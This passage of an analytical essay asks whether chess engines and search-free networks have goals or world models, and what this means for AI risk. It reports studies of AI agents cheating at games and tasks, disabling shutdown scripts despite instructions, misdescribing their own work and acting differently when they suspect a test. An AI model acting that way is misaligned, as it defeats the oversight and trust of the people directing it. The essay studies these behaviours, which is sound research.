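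Christiano objects that the pessimists switch from one meaning of "want" to the other in their argument. If wanting X means proposing good plans for X when asked, then a developer can change what the AI wants by asking for something else. Arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe depend on developers being unable to do this.

Soares's defence is that nobody can plan a large project completely in advance, because the world is so large that too many events could upset the plan. The system therefore has to keep working out what to do as it goes. Christiano replied that a user could simply ask the same question again at each step.

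Another participant pointed out that the answer may depend on what one counts as the system. Even if a language model has no goal of its own, a program could repeatedly prompt it for the next step towards X and carry out each answer. The model and program together may then pursue X as persistently as Stockfish pursues checkmate. Developers build most present-day agents roughly this way.

That is a good reason to examine whole agents as well as the models inside them. But as long as such an agent's goal is a piece of text, its owner can edit that text unless the agent prevents this. Christiano's distinction therefore still holds, and it suggests checking whether an agent gives up a goal when someone tells it to. Chess results provide no evidence on this, because a chess network never receives such a request.

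### What legal moves leave undetermined

Suppose an agent's goal gives each action a a score

U(a) = V(a) + k · D(a)

where V is how much the action helps to win the game and D is its effect on everything outside the game. The number k determines how much the agent cares about the outside world, and in which direction. If every available action is a legal chess move, D is the same for all of them. The agent then picks the move with the highest V, whether k is zero, 1,000 or −1,000. Someone could watch it play a million games and learn nothing about k. Once the agent gets a single action that does affect the outside world, k may decide what it does.

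The same reasoning applies to different descriptions of the wish to win. The goals in this table produce identical play and lead to different behavior only when other actions become possible.

| Goal | Choosing among legal moves | Able to edit the stored position | Told to stop during the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a strong legal move in any position that appears | Plays the strongest move | Leaves it alone | Stops |
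| Have the computer record a win | Plays the strongest move | Edits it | Tries to continue |
| Do what the user would approve of | Plays the strongest move | Leaves it alone or asks | Stops |

These differences don't show up in games with closed rules. The program around a chess network considers only legal moves, so training never has to give the network a preference for fair play.

Even in a board game, a system's play can leave its goal unclear. In close games, DeepMind's chess transformer seems to be aiming for checkmate. Only its indecision in won positions shows that it is instead picking the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

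Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that the problem is general. They examine a measure of goal-directedness based on how well a system's actions can be predicted by assuming it pursues a given goal. A mouse that keeps heading for a piece of cheese scores highly, but it might be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Adding a condition to a goal creates a new goal, and the mouse's past behaviour may fit both equally well. In a maze with no cheese, all routes are equally good for getting cheese, so random wandering looks the same as the best possible search.

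Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, but their examples don't require so strong a conclusion. An experimenter can swap the cheese for something else that is filling, just as researchers moved the coin in CoinRun, and each change rules out some candidate goals. The remaining goals may still lead to different behavior in untested situations, but the experimenter can predict more than before.

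None of those changes is possible while the agent can only make legal moves. Stockfish's persistence against its opponents is therefore no evidence that a general AI would resist its owners. Nor is it reassuring that chess programs never resist being switched off. MIRI makes a similar point about people elsewhere in *The Problem*. You can't learn whether someone would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching.

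### Giving the player access to the computer

In early 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, had AI models play chess in an environment where they could alter the board. It suspected that reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through hard problems, would get around obstacles even when people didn't want them to.

The researchers let each language model run commands on a computer. In the prompt, they told it to win against a powerful chess engine, explained which command submitted a move, and invited it to look around before starting a game as Black. The engine was Stockfish, so the model had essentially no chance of winning by playing chess. The model could write out its reasoning between moves, and the researchers read it.

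TIME reported results for seven models, each tested in hundreds of trials. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to bypass the game in 37% of trials and DeepSeek R1 in 11%. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6% of trials. In one game it wrote that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then altered the stored position to give itself a winning advantage, and Stockfish resigned.

The other five models (o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and QwQ-32B-Preview) did not cheat unless the researchers gave them hints. According to *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from almost never cheating to cheating more than two-thirds of the time when the prompt called Stockfish "exceptionally strong" and "immune to confusion". Even calling it "powerful" made cheating more common.

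The percentages are rough. Companies change their models without announcing it, and o1-preview's rate dropped after preliminary tests, which the researchers then left out. R1 may have underperformed because heavy public demand made the service unstable and limited its thinking time. Palisade Research later repeated the test with OpenAI's o3 and found a larger effect. It also acknowledges that most research of this type gives only existence proofs, which show that a model can behave in some way but reveal little about when or why. The study was restrained about the wider danger, commenting that "we are not there yet" on the *Terminator* scenario of an AI controlling all military and civilian infrastructure (quoted in Morris, 2025, *Sore loser*).

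### Whether it was cheating

López reports in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* that the biologist Carl Bergstrom thought it wildly anthropomorphic to give a model a task and then accuse it of cheating for using the moves available to it, which included rewriting the position. Nobody had told the models to make only legal moves. López adds that if researchers had done so and the models had ignored the instruction, that would be a real alignment problem, meaning a failure to make AI act as its designers intend.

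Another critic compared the models to a programmer who wants to see how Stockfish handles a lost position and might edit the game file without hesitation. The models didn't break through any security or gain an advantage over a person who expected a fair game.

These are fair criticisms of the headlines. The prompt was ambiguous, and "hacking" suggests a break-in that didn't happen. But the ambiguity can't fully explain the tampering. Five of the seven models received the same task and didn't tamper with the game, and o1-preview's reasoning included a distinction between winning and winning fairly.

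o1-preview won by taking an action that wasn't a chess move, which no chess program could do. So the reassuring observation in *Chess bots do not have goals*, that chess programs ignore all the real-world ways to win, doesn't apply to general models that can play chess. The study gives less support to the claim that such models have a lasting desire to win, because o1-preview had been asked to win. It behaved like Christiano's system with a requested goal, and it chose a means that the person asking may not have intended.

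### How 2026 models behave in similar tests

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later test from the Center for AI Safety, addresses several of these objections. It tested nine agents on ten kinds of task, including chess and Go. In the board games, the agent starts from a favourable position against another AI model, so it has a chance of winning honestly. The opponent's settings show how to reach a game engine that would supply strong moves. The test counts using the engine as cheating, but not finding this information.

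The table compares the board games with the average for the eight other categories that have a cheating rate. The tenth category measures how far an agent shifts its estimates to please the user, so the average leaves it out.

| Agent | Cheating in chess and Go | Average in eight other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 89% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 56% |
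| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 55% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 81% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 80% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 84% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated at the board games but had the highest cheating rate elsewhere. Claude Fable 5.1 almost never cheated at the board games, yet it cheated every time in a category that involved preparing documents for clients. An agent's good conduct in board games is therefore a poor guide to its conduct in other work, even when it could have cheated at the games.

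These results also count against a simple link between ability and ruthlessness. Earlier models such as GPT-5 cheated less on matched tasks, partly because they found fewer opportunities to cheat, as the pessimists would expect. But Claude Opus 5.5, which also had the best score on Cognition's hard coding benchmark in October, cheated least. Soares could correctly reply that an agent that persists by honest means still "wants" its target, but then wanting in this sense isn't dangerous by itself. The danger depends on whether the agent treats people's restrictions as part of the task or as obstacles to it.

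Small changes to the set-up had large effects. Phan and colleagues repeated a 2026 chess test by Dean Valentine in which the agent faces Stockfish and can reach a second engine. The stated aim in the original prompt was to measure the agent's ability to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". When the team changed that sentence to refer to playing "with other players", GPT-6 Astra's rate of using the second engine fell from 90% to 15%, and Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to zero.

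Each figure comes from only 20 games, but chance alone would produce even the smaller drop about one time in 50. The opponent was equally strong under both prompts, so the difference must come from how the agents interpreted the task. This supports Bergstrom's suspicion that wording explains much of what looks like cheating.

This doesn't explain all of the cheating. In another experiment, the team added one sentence to the *CheatBench* prompts, either an instruction to solve the problem without help or simply "Don't cheat!" In chess, Astra and Fable 5.1 never used the engine after either reminder. Muse Spark 1.3 still used it in 27% of games after the first and 20% after the second, and Gemini 3.8 Flash used it in 73% and 87%. By López's standard, using the engine despite these reminders is a real alignment problem, and it affects some current models far more than others.

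Similar behaviour has appeared outside such planted tests. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra reportedly downloaded and ran a leading human-written bot for the strategy game *StarCraft: Brood War* during a tournament. Lane (2026), in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft*, treated this as stealing a person's work, while IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026) described a debate over whether it was rule-breaking or resourcefulness. Models have reportedly cheated outside games too. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in an AISI study cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

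### Would they give up the goal?

In all these cases, an agent used improper means to reach an assigned goal. Christiano asked whether an agent would abandon its goal on request. The reminders in *CheatBench* bear on this only indirectly, because they restrict how the agent may win without changing the goal. Still, a short sentence stopped Astra and Fable 5.1 from using the engine, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests that their behaviour followed the instructions they had at the time.

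Palisade Research's shutdown experiments come closer. Palisade reports that some leading reasoning models disabled a shutdown script to continue their tasks, and that some did so after explicit instructions not to. MIRI's argument predicts this behaviour, and chess programs could never have revealed it. It doesn't prove that the models had a goal of their own, because they may have been giving too much weight to their assigned task, though that distinction might not help someone much when trying to switch off a powerful agent.

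Results like these are also becoming harder to interpret, because models may behave differently when they know someone is testing them. In *CheatBench*, such suspicion didn't seem to reduce cheating. Agents that said they suspected the task was a test of honesty cheated in 75% of cases, compared with 62% for the rest.

A newer model may behave differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time and added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Across a wider set of planted temptations, Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of cases, against about 30% for Opus 5.5. But closer inspection showed that Fable 5.2 had sometimes described its own solutions falsely, and peralice tentatively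 thinks that it lies and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does.

That work took a few days and covered a single model, and peralice later became less sure that the model was especially suspicious of tests. If the pattern holds, developers will need ways to check a model's behavior that don't look like tests, and a planted chess engine is by now fairly recognizable as a test.

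## From play without search to danger without a world model

An agent that disables a shutdown script to finish its task has to get some predictions right. The script would stop it, the task would then stay unfinished, and changing the file will prevent this. Some risk optimists doubt that current AI models can make such predictions about the wider world, and they see this as a reason not to fear them. Their argument has three premises:

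1. A system that pursues a goal dangerously, against people who are trying to stop it, has to predict what its actions will lead to.
2. Such predictions require a world model.
3. Current AI models have no world model and just produce the outputs that training made likely.

If all three are true, current models can't be dangerous in this way. They could still cause harm through accidents or misuse, since neither requires the model to have foresight.

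Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, is the best-known person who reasons roughly like this. He has said for years that language models lack a world model and can't really plan, and he has dismissed fears that they threaten humanity. In 2024 he wrote that people should have some hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before they urgently work on controlling systems smarter than themselves. But he doesn't think a world model would make AI dangerous. He wants to build systems that have one, and expects limits built into their objectives to keep them safe. He uses the third premise mainly to argue that today's systems are too limited to be a threat.

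### Beliefs about consequences

Some researchers who think certain kinds of AI are dangerous also support the first premise. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, write that goal-directed agents must have beliefs about the consequences of their actions. They don't defend this at length because they consider it common knowledge. They add that these beliefs need not be in a dedicated part of the program, so the absence of a component labelled "world model" doesn't show that a system lacks one.

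Their paper is about imitation learners, which predict what a person would do and then do it. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an AI that did so would be imitating humans very poorly. The paper doesn't argue that current models lack a world model.

Cohen and Hutter use the premise about beliefs to answer an argument from Yudkowsky. He argues that predicting people well may require deciding what to pay attention to, and that the part of the program that decides this has the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to reach with control over humanity, so this part might try to take control.

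They answer that two accounts could explain such a component's past experience. In the simpler one, its choices affect only the calculation it is part of, while in the other they also affect the outside world. Both accounts fit everything that has happened so far, because a computer's calculations normally change nothing outside until they produce an output. The component would therefore favour the simpler account, in which it has no way to influence the world, even though it would need a great deal of information about the world to predict people.

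This makes the optimists' argument more precise. A system can contain a lot of knowledge about the world without a model of what its own actions do there, and dangerous plans require such a model. But the argument doesn't apply to most current agents. An agent that runs commands on a computer and reads the results has thousands of examples of its actions affecting things outside its own calculations, so its experience no longer fits the simpler account in which its actions affect only those calculations.

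### The counterexample from chess and Go

Pessimists can use search-free play to attack the first premise. AlphaGo Zero's network can beat strong opponents without search. If reaching an outcome against opposition doesn't require prediction in Go, perhaps it doesn't elsewhere. People seem to make this argument in informal discussion, but it doesn't appear in any of the research papers discussed below.

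A newly hatched cuckoo is a similar example. While still blind, it pushes the other eggs out of the nest and so gets all the food its foster parents bring. It presumably doesn't foresee any of this. Natural selection favoured the behaviour over many generations, so the chick can defeat its rivals without a plan.

But the cuckoo's behaviour works only because its ancestors faced the same situation repeatedly. A system can learn a good reaction to a familiar obstacle without understanding the obstacle, as long as training rewards that reaction. No AI has had millions of practice attempts at taking power from people. To succeed at such a task on its first attempt, an AI would probably need a way to predict what new actions would do. The first premise is therefore weak for familiar situations but much stronger for new ones.

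Search-free play is also an ambiguous counterexample, because a network can use predictions without running a search program. It might compute likely future moves internally, in the single pass that chooses its own move. It might instead have learned what each move does to the position, and judge the result without following any line of play. Or it might do neither, and work like a compressed table of good moves. This last case is the only one in which search-free play would show that skill doesn't need prediction, and we can't tell from a network's moves alone whether it applies.

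### Looking for later moves inside Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a 2024 paper by Erik Jenner and colleagues, investigates this in Leela's network. The network is convenient to study because it keeps a separate set of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares and updates them in each of its 15 layers.

The team began with 900,000 chess puzzles. It discarded those that the full Leela network got wrong and those that a weaker version could solve, since rules of thumb might be enough to solve the easier ones. About 22,500 remained. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a white rook moves to h4, checkmating Black. If the network looks ahead, the rook's move should already influence its choice of the knight move.

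To test this, the researchers made a small change to each puzzle, such as adding or removing a piece, that changed the network's preferred move. They then ran the network on the original puzzle but replaced the activations for one square, at one layer, with those from the changed version. If this greatly reduced the network's odds of choosing the correct first move, that square held information the network needed.

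In the middle layers, the square where the later move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activations at layer 10 lowered the odds, on average, by enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The most influential other square, excluding the square of the first move and the square the team had changed, would have reduced 50% only to about 37%.

A second experiment tested attention, the part of a transformer that passes information between squares. The team found one component that often carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first move. Setting the single number that controls this flow to zero would reduce a 50% probability for the correct move to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the component's other 4,095 numbers to zero had much less effect.

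Finally, the team trained a probe, a small program for reading specific information from a network's activations. It identified the player's later move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random parameters, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself.

The first two experiments are more convincing than the probe because they showed that changing the network's activations changed its choice, whereas a probe can find information that the network never uses. But all three experiments followed a single line of play in unusually tactical positions. In a discussion of the results, Jenner said the mechanisms seem much rarer in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions.

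*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to longer lines, counting each player's turn as one move. A probe could still predict the seventh move slightly better than chance. Cruz also studied 609 positions in which the network was almost evenly split between two good first moves. Disturbing the square of a later move in one line often made the network favour the first move of the other. This suggests that the network's choice depends on more than one possible line, which is closer to search than anything in the original study.

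### Look-ahead or a large stock of patterns

A sceptical reader of Jenner's study suggested that the network might instead have learned a huge number of patterns that each cover several moves. One such pattern might be that a knight sacrifice on g6 tends to work when the enemy king is on h8, a rook can reach the h-file and no enemy piece can block the check. This pattern also depends on the rook's later square, so disturbing that square would spoil it. The experiments would then give the same results even if the network had no general method of looking ahead.

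The two explanations predict different play in unfamiliar positions. Suppose the training data never included a bishop blocking this checkmate. A player who looks ahead imagines the rook's move, sees that the bishop can block, and rejects the knight sacrifice, while a player who relies on the pattern makes the sacrifice and loses the knight.

To distinguish looking ahead from relying on patterns, the sceptic proposed training a network both to choose moves and to recognize forced checkmates, but removing one type of combination from the checkmate examples only. The network could still recognize those mates if it plays through the moves internally, but should miss them if it relies on patterns. No one in the discussion had run this experiment.

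Jenner answered that no sharp line separates the two explanations. A pattern might apply only to exact squares, to a whole file, to any file, or to traps for the queen as well as the king. The more widely it applies, the more it resembles a general method. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle and noted that the same attention components seem to work across a broad range of positions.

The sceptic then ran a different test on 1,895 composed chess problems, each with only one winning move. Leela's network found the first move in slightly more than half. If it had detected the forced win, its value output should have been close to certain victory, but the output was about a 40% chance of winning on the mates it solved and 30% on those it missed. Longer mates weren't harder for it than shorter ones, though one would expect them to be harder for a player that calculates.

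Jenner replied that composed problems are so hard that the network often gets the first move right without identifying why it works. The sceptic accepted that the results also fit a mixture of patterns and look-ahead, and Jenner agreed that look-ahead may account for only a small part of Leela's strength. Miłosz and colleagues found that success fell sharply as forced mates got longer, but they required every move to be correct, so longer mates also gave the network more chances to make a mistake.

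In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced the calculations of a newer Leela network in more detail. They broke its activations down into "features", internal signals that often have a recognizable meaning, such as "an enemy rook defends this square", and measured how strongly each feature influenced each candidate move.

The features behind the network's top two moves were mostly different. When Lin and colleagues took the 100 most influential features for each move, the overlap averaged 7%, or about 13 shared features. It fell to 1.6% when the network rated one move clearly above the other. The network therefore seems to assess rival moves partly in parallel, though this doesn't show that it calculates the replies to each.

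In one position, the queen could give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7. A program that searched just one move ahead would have found this checkmate, but the network gave it a probability of only 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. When the researchers copied the signal for a defending rook onto h7, the checkmate's probability fell to 9.3%. The network evidently uses information about what the opponent could do next.

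Together, these studies make it likely that information about later moves helps determine the network's choice in some positions. They don't establish that it has a general method for working out consequences, and Cruz says the results can't show whether it is truly planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. Either way, the network is a poor example of skill without prediction, because even the patterns would contain information about what can happen next. The difference matters more for how well the skill would extend to new situations, where a general method would be far more useful than a set of patterns.

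### When the network finds a move and plays another

Poor play doesn't prove that look-ahead is missing, either. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed the activations after each layer of Leela's network through its output stage to see which move the network would choose if its calculation stopped there.

In thousands of puzzles, the network ranked the correct move first at an earlier layer but not in its final output. The team selected 8,648 of these puzzles and repeated the earlier look-ahead experiments on them. The effects were somewhat smaller than for solved puzzles but otherwise similar, so the network had processed the winning line even though it played a different move.

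Most of the lost solutions involved giving up material. In 68% of cases, the network finally chose a move that neither captured anything nor gave check. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which is usually sensible in chess but wrong in positions that call for a sacrifice. They tested this by shifting the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

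The last layer still makes the network much stronger overall. A player that used the move from the layer before it was rated 1670 in the team's tournament, compared with 2268 for the complete network. The preference for safety makes the network miss some brilliant moves but evidently helps it in ordinary games.

The error probably occurred because the network's training hadn't included such positions, so it applied a pattern that worked elsewhere. The training goal was not at fault. When the team ran Leela's training search on these puzzles, it put 93% of its visits on the correct move on average, so training on them would have rewarded the solution.

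This makes it risky to infer what a network can't do from its mistakes. A network that seems to miss an obvious consequence may have computed it, only for another tendency to override the result. A small change in training or circumstances might then reverse the outcome, so an optimist may be wrong to conclude from the mistake that the network can't anticipate such consequences. A pessimist should be equally careful, because look-ahead found inside a network doesn't necessarily control what the network does.

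### Plans in a box-pushing game

The clearest evidence of planning without a search program comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible. In 2019, researchers at DeepMind introduced an agent that plays Sokoban well without explicit search or a separate component that simulates the game. It also solved more puzzles when given extra time before its first move. These results suggested planning, though learned habits might have produced the same behaviour.

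In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of such an agent. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does.

In each of its three layers, the agent stores 32 numbers for each square of the grid. The team trained probes on these numbers to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the picture of the board.

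Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In some examples the agent began with an obvious route that turned out to be impossible, then switched to a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the routes became more accurate predictions of its later actions.

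To check that the agent used these plans, the team built levels with a short route and a long route. The agent normally took the short one. The researchers then altered its activations to represent never using the short route and starting along the long one. They counted the change as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made equally large changes in random directions.

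| Route the team tried to change | Layer altered | Success with the plan's own signals | Success with random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's path | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| The agent's path | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| The agent's path | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's path | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| A box's path | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| A box's path | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The team changed the agent's behaviour over a whole level by editing the agent's record of what it would do later. This result is hard to explain if the agent only reacts to the current position. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from individual examples.

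Sokoban is also a favourable case. The agent sees the whole board, every action has a definite result, and the layout of the agent's memory matches the grid. Unlike Leela's network, the agent keeps its memory from one step to the next and runs several rounds of calculation before each action. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

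Even so, the agent is a counterexample to one version of the third premise. It had no built-in world model, but training on rewards alone led it to represent how its actions would affect the boxes. A system designed without a world model may therefore still learn one in training.

### Learning what moves do

If predicting the future improves play, training for skill may favour networks that predict. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu et al., 2025) tested whether prediction improves play by building DiffuSearch, a chess network that predicts future positions as part of choosing a move.

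DiffuSearch uses diffusion, a method better known from image generators. It starts with the current position, followed by blanks for its next move and the next few positions and replies. Over 20 rounds, it fills the blanks with guesses, repeatedly erasing the least probable ones and replacing them. The guesses influence one another, so a predicted reply can change the move that comes before it. This counts as search-free play because no separate program generates positions or compares lines, but the network plainly has a world model of chess.

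Trained on data from 10,000 games, DiffuSearch was rated 1728 in the team's own tournament. A similar network that predicted only the next move was rated 1075, and adding 100 simulations of explicit search raised a network of this kind only to 1186. With data from 100,000 games, DiffuSearch reached 1995 and the network that predicted only the next move reached 1467.

The most useful experiment varied what the network learned to predict. The table shows how often its move matched Stockfish's choice.

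| Training target | Matching moves |
|---|---|
| Next move only | 22.1% |
| Next move, plus random moves and unrelated positions | 22.7% |
| Next move, plus random moves and the positions they really lead to | 39.5% |
| Next move, plus Stockfish's moves and the positions they lead to | 41.3% |

Nearly all the improvement came from learning how moves change the board, even when the later moves were random. Using good later moves instead of random ones added less than two percentage points. When the network had to predict Stockfish's future moves without the positions between them, its accuracy fell to 15.1%. Knowledge of the game's dynamics therefore helped the network choose good moves in a way that a list of future moves did not.

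The comparison with explicit search is less impressive than it looks. These networks had about 7 million parameters and little training data, and search works badly when the network guiding it misjudges positions. DiffuSearch's predictions also quickly became unreliable. By the fourth move ahead, only about half of its predicted moves were legal. It learned from moves chosen by Stockfish, which uses search, so its skill again came from search.

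Prediction was deliberately built into DiffuSearch, so its success isn't evidence that Leela's network or a language model contains the same thing. An ordinary transformer trained on the same sequences of moves and positions reached only 27.4%. But the result weakens the pessimists' counterexample by showing that two search-free players can differ greatly in how much they predict.

### Reversing the rules of tic-tac-toe

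In the 2018 essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used two hypothetical programs that play tic-tac-toe perfectly to illustrate how little play can reveal about a player. One uses minimax, which searches every continuation and assumes that both sides choose their best moves. The other looks up its move for each position in a table. If the table contains the moves minimax would choose, nobody can tell the programs apart by playing against them.

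Now suppose the rules change so that whoever gets three in a row loses. Take this position, with X to move:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| X | X | |
| O | O | |
| | | |

Both programs fill the top row and win under the usual rules, but that move loses at once under the new ones. The minimax program gives it a value of −1 and plays in the bottom row instead, where any of the three squares secures at least a draw. The second program completes the top row and loses because its table still contains the old move.

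Shah suggests that calling a system goal-directed should help us predict what it will do in new circumstances. We can predict the minimax program's moves under both sets of rules by assuming it is trying to win, but the same assumption works for the table only as long as the rules stay the same. The networks that failed at easier versions of Atari games behaved more like the table.

However, a player that fails this test may still have foresight that it can't direct towards a new goal. The minimax program is given the new rule, but the table is given nothing. A network might look many moves ahead but have the old aim built into its parameters. It would then use its foresight to get three in a row and lose, just as the table does.

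Jenner suspects that Leela compares lines of play without storing the aim of winning in any one place, so a developer would have nothing to swap for a different aim. Such a network would contain look-ahead but would be very unlike the general planner that many pessimists have in mind, which can apply the same planning ability to any goal.

A reader of Shah's essay argued that filling in the table took a process aimed at winning. Shah agreed, but replied that this goal need not be long-term or inside the AI system. Search-free chess networks fit this description well. They learned from moves or evaluations that a search program produced, so much of the foresight in their play came from a program that is no longer running.

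### What competence at many goals requires

A lookup table can play one game without a model of how the game works. But in 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that, under certain conditions, anyone who can observe the choices of an agent that handles many different goals can recover a model of its environment from them.

The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action's outcome probabilities are fixed, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it always sees which state it is in. The agent must also be able to pursue every goal in a large class, such as reaching one state and then another, or carrying out either of two such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of such steps it contains. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance,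 where δ is its failure rate.

Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and let P̂ be the estimate that someone can calculate from the agent's choices. Then, for n greater than 1,

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose pushing a door opens it 80% of the time, and the agent's failure rate is 10%. The estimate of that probability from the agent's choices is within about 0.19 of the true value for goals of depth 11, 0.06 for depth 101, and 0.02 for depth 1,001. The better an agent is at long goals, the more accurate the model that its choices must reflect.

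The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two goals. One is for the door to open at most k times in 100 pushes, and the other is for it to open more than k times. The agent's first action shows which goal it is attempting. A competent agent chooses "more than 50" when k is 50 and "at most 95" when k is 95. Its choice switches when k is near 80, so an observer can estimate the door's chance of opening without looking inside the agent.

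This method doesn't work on a player with one goal, because nobody can offer it a different bet. Suppose an agent only ever wants to get through a door, and can either push or pull. It will push whether the chances of success are 90% for pushing and 10% for pulling, or 60% and 40%, so its behaviour can't reveal which odds it faces. A chess network similarly receives a board but never a goal, so the theorem leaves open whether it contains a model of the game. Richens and colleagues also showed that agents competent only at immediate, one-step goals need not contain a model.

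The theorem proves that the agent's choices contain the information, but not that the agent has a separate world model or uses one to plan. An enormous table listing an action for every combination of goal and situation would also satisfy the theorem. Such a table quickly becomes impractical, because with 100 possible steps there are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, different sequences of ten. Learning how the world works and deriving actions from that is far more compact, so it is the more plausible solution for a real network.

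The theorem's conditions are also hard to meet outside games, where agents rarely see everything relevant and the effects of their actions change. No current AI comes close to the best possible performance on every long goal, either. The theorem therefore can't prove that today's language models have a world model. But it gives a reason to expect one as systems become competent at a wider range of long tasks, which AI companies are trying to achieve.

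### What each side may infer

Pessimists can't use Leela or DiffuSearch to prove that a system could be dangerous without predicting anything, because both seem to use predictions. AlphaGo Zero's network may too. The narrower, practical lesson from search-free play is that leaving out the search program doesn't remove foresight, since training can produce some inside the network.

The same evidence is also a problem for the optimists. They can defend their first premise by pointing out that strong search-free players look ahead, but Leela's network and the Sokoban agent learned to do this without being explicitly trained to. If foresight can develop this way in systems that play a single game, optimists can't assume that much larger models lack it just because they were trained to predict text or collect rewards.

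The third premise has a more direct problem in 2026, because it is no longer reasonable to say that current AI has no world model at all. GPT-6 Astra writes down the rules of unfamiliar games and plans with them, and the models that broke into the Zero Energy network ran experiments on its defences. Some of this knowledge is in notes and programs the model writes rather than in its parameters, but an agent can act on a written world model just as well as on an internal one.

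Optimists can still argue that these models are poor where it matters most. The agents that ran shops were bad at anticipating customers' behavior, and predicting how governments, companies and security staff would respond to a hostile AI is surely harder. This is a reasonable argument that current systems would fail at a long campaign to take power. It is much less reassuring about smaller acts, since disabling a shutdown script takes only an accurate idea of what one file does. The argument also depends on how good the models are now, and developers are working to improve them.

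One reader of Jenner's work hoped the same methods could eventually reveal an AI's plans, including plans to seize power, before it carried them out. Jenner was more cautious. Chess has a simple, fully known world model, and researchers can use stronger engines to identify which future line to look for. Neither is true of an AI at work in the real world. Even for Leela, researchers couldn't tell from the results whether the network is trying to win or pursuing something else that usually goes along with winning.
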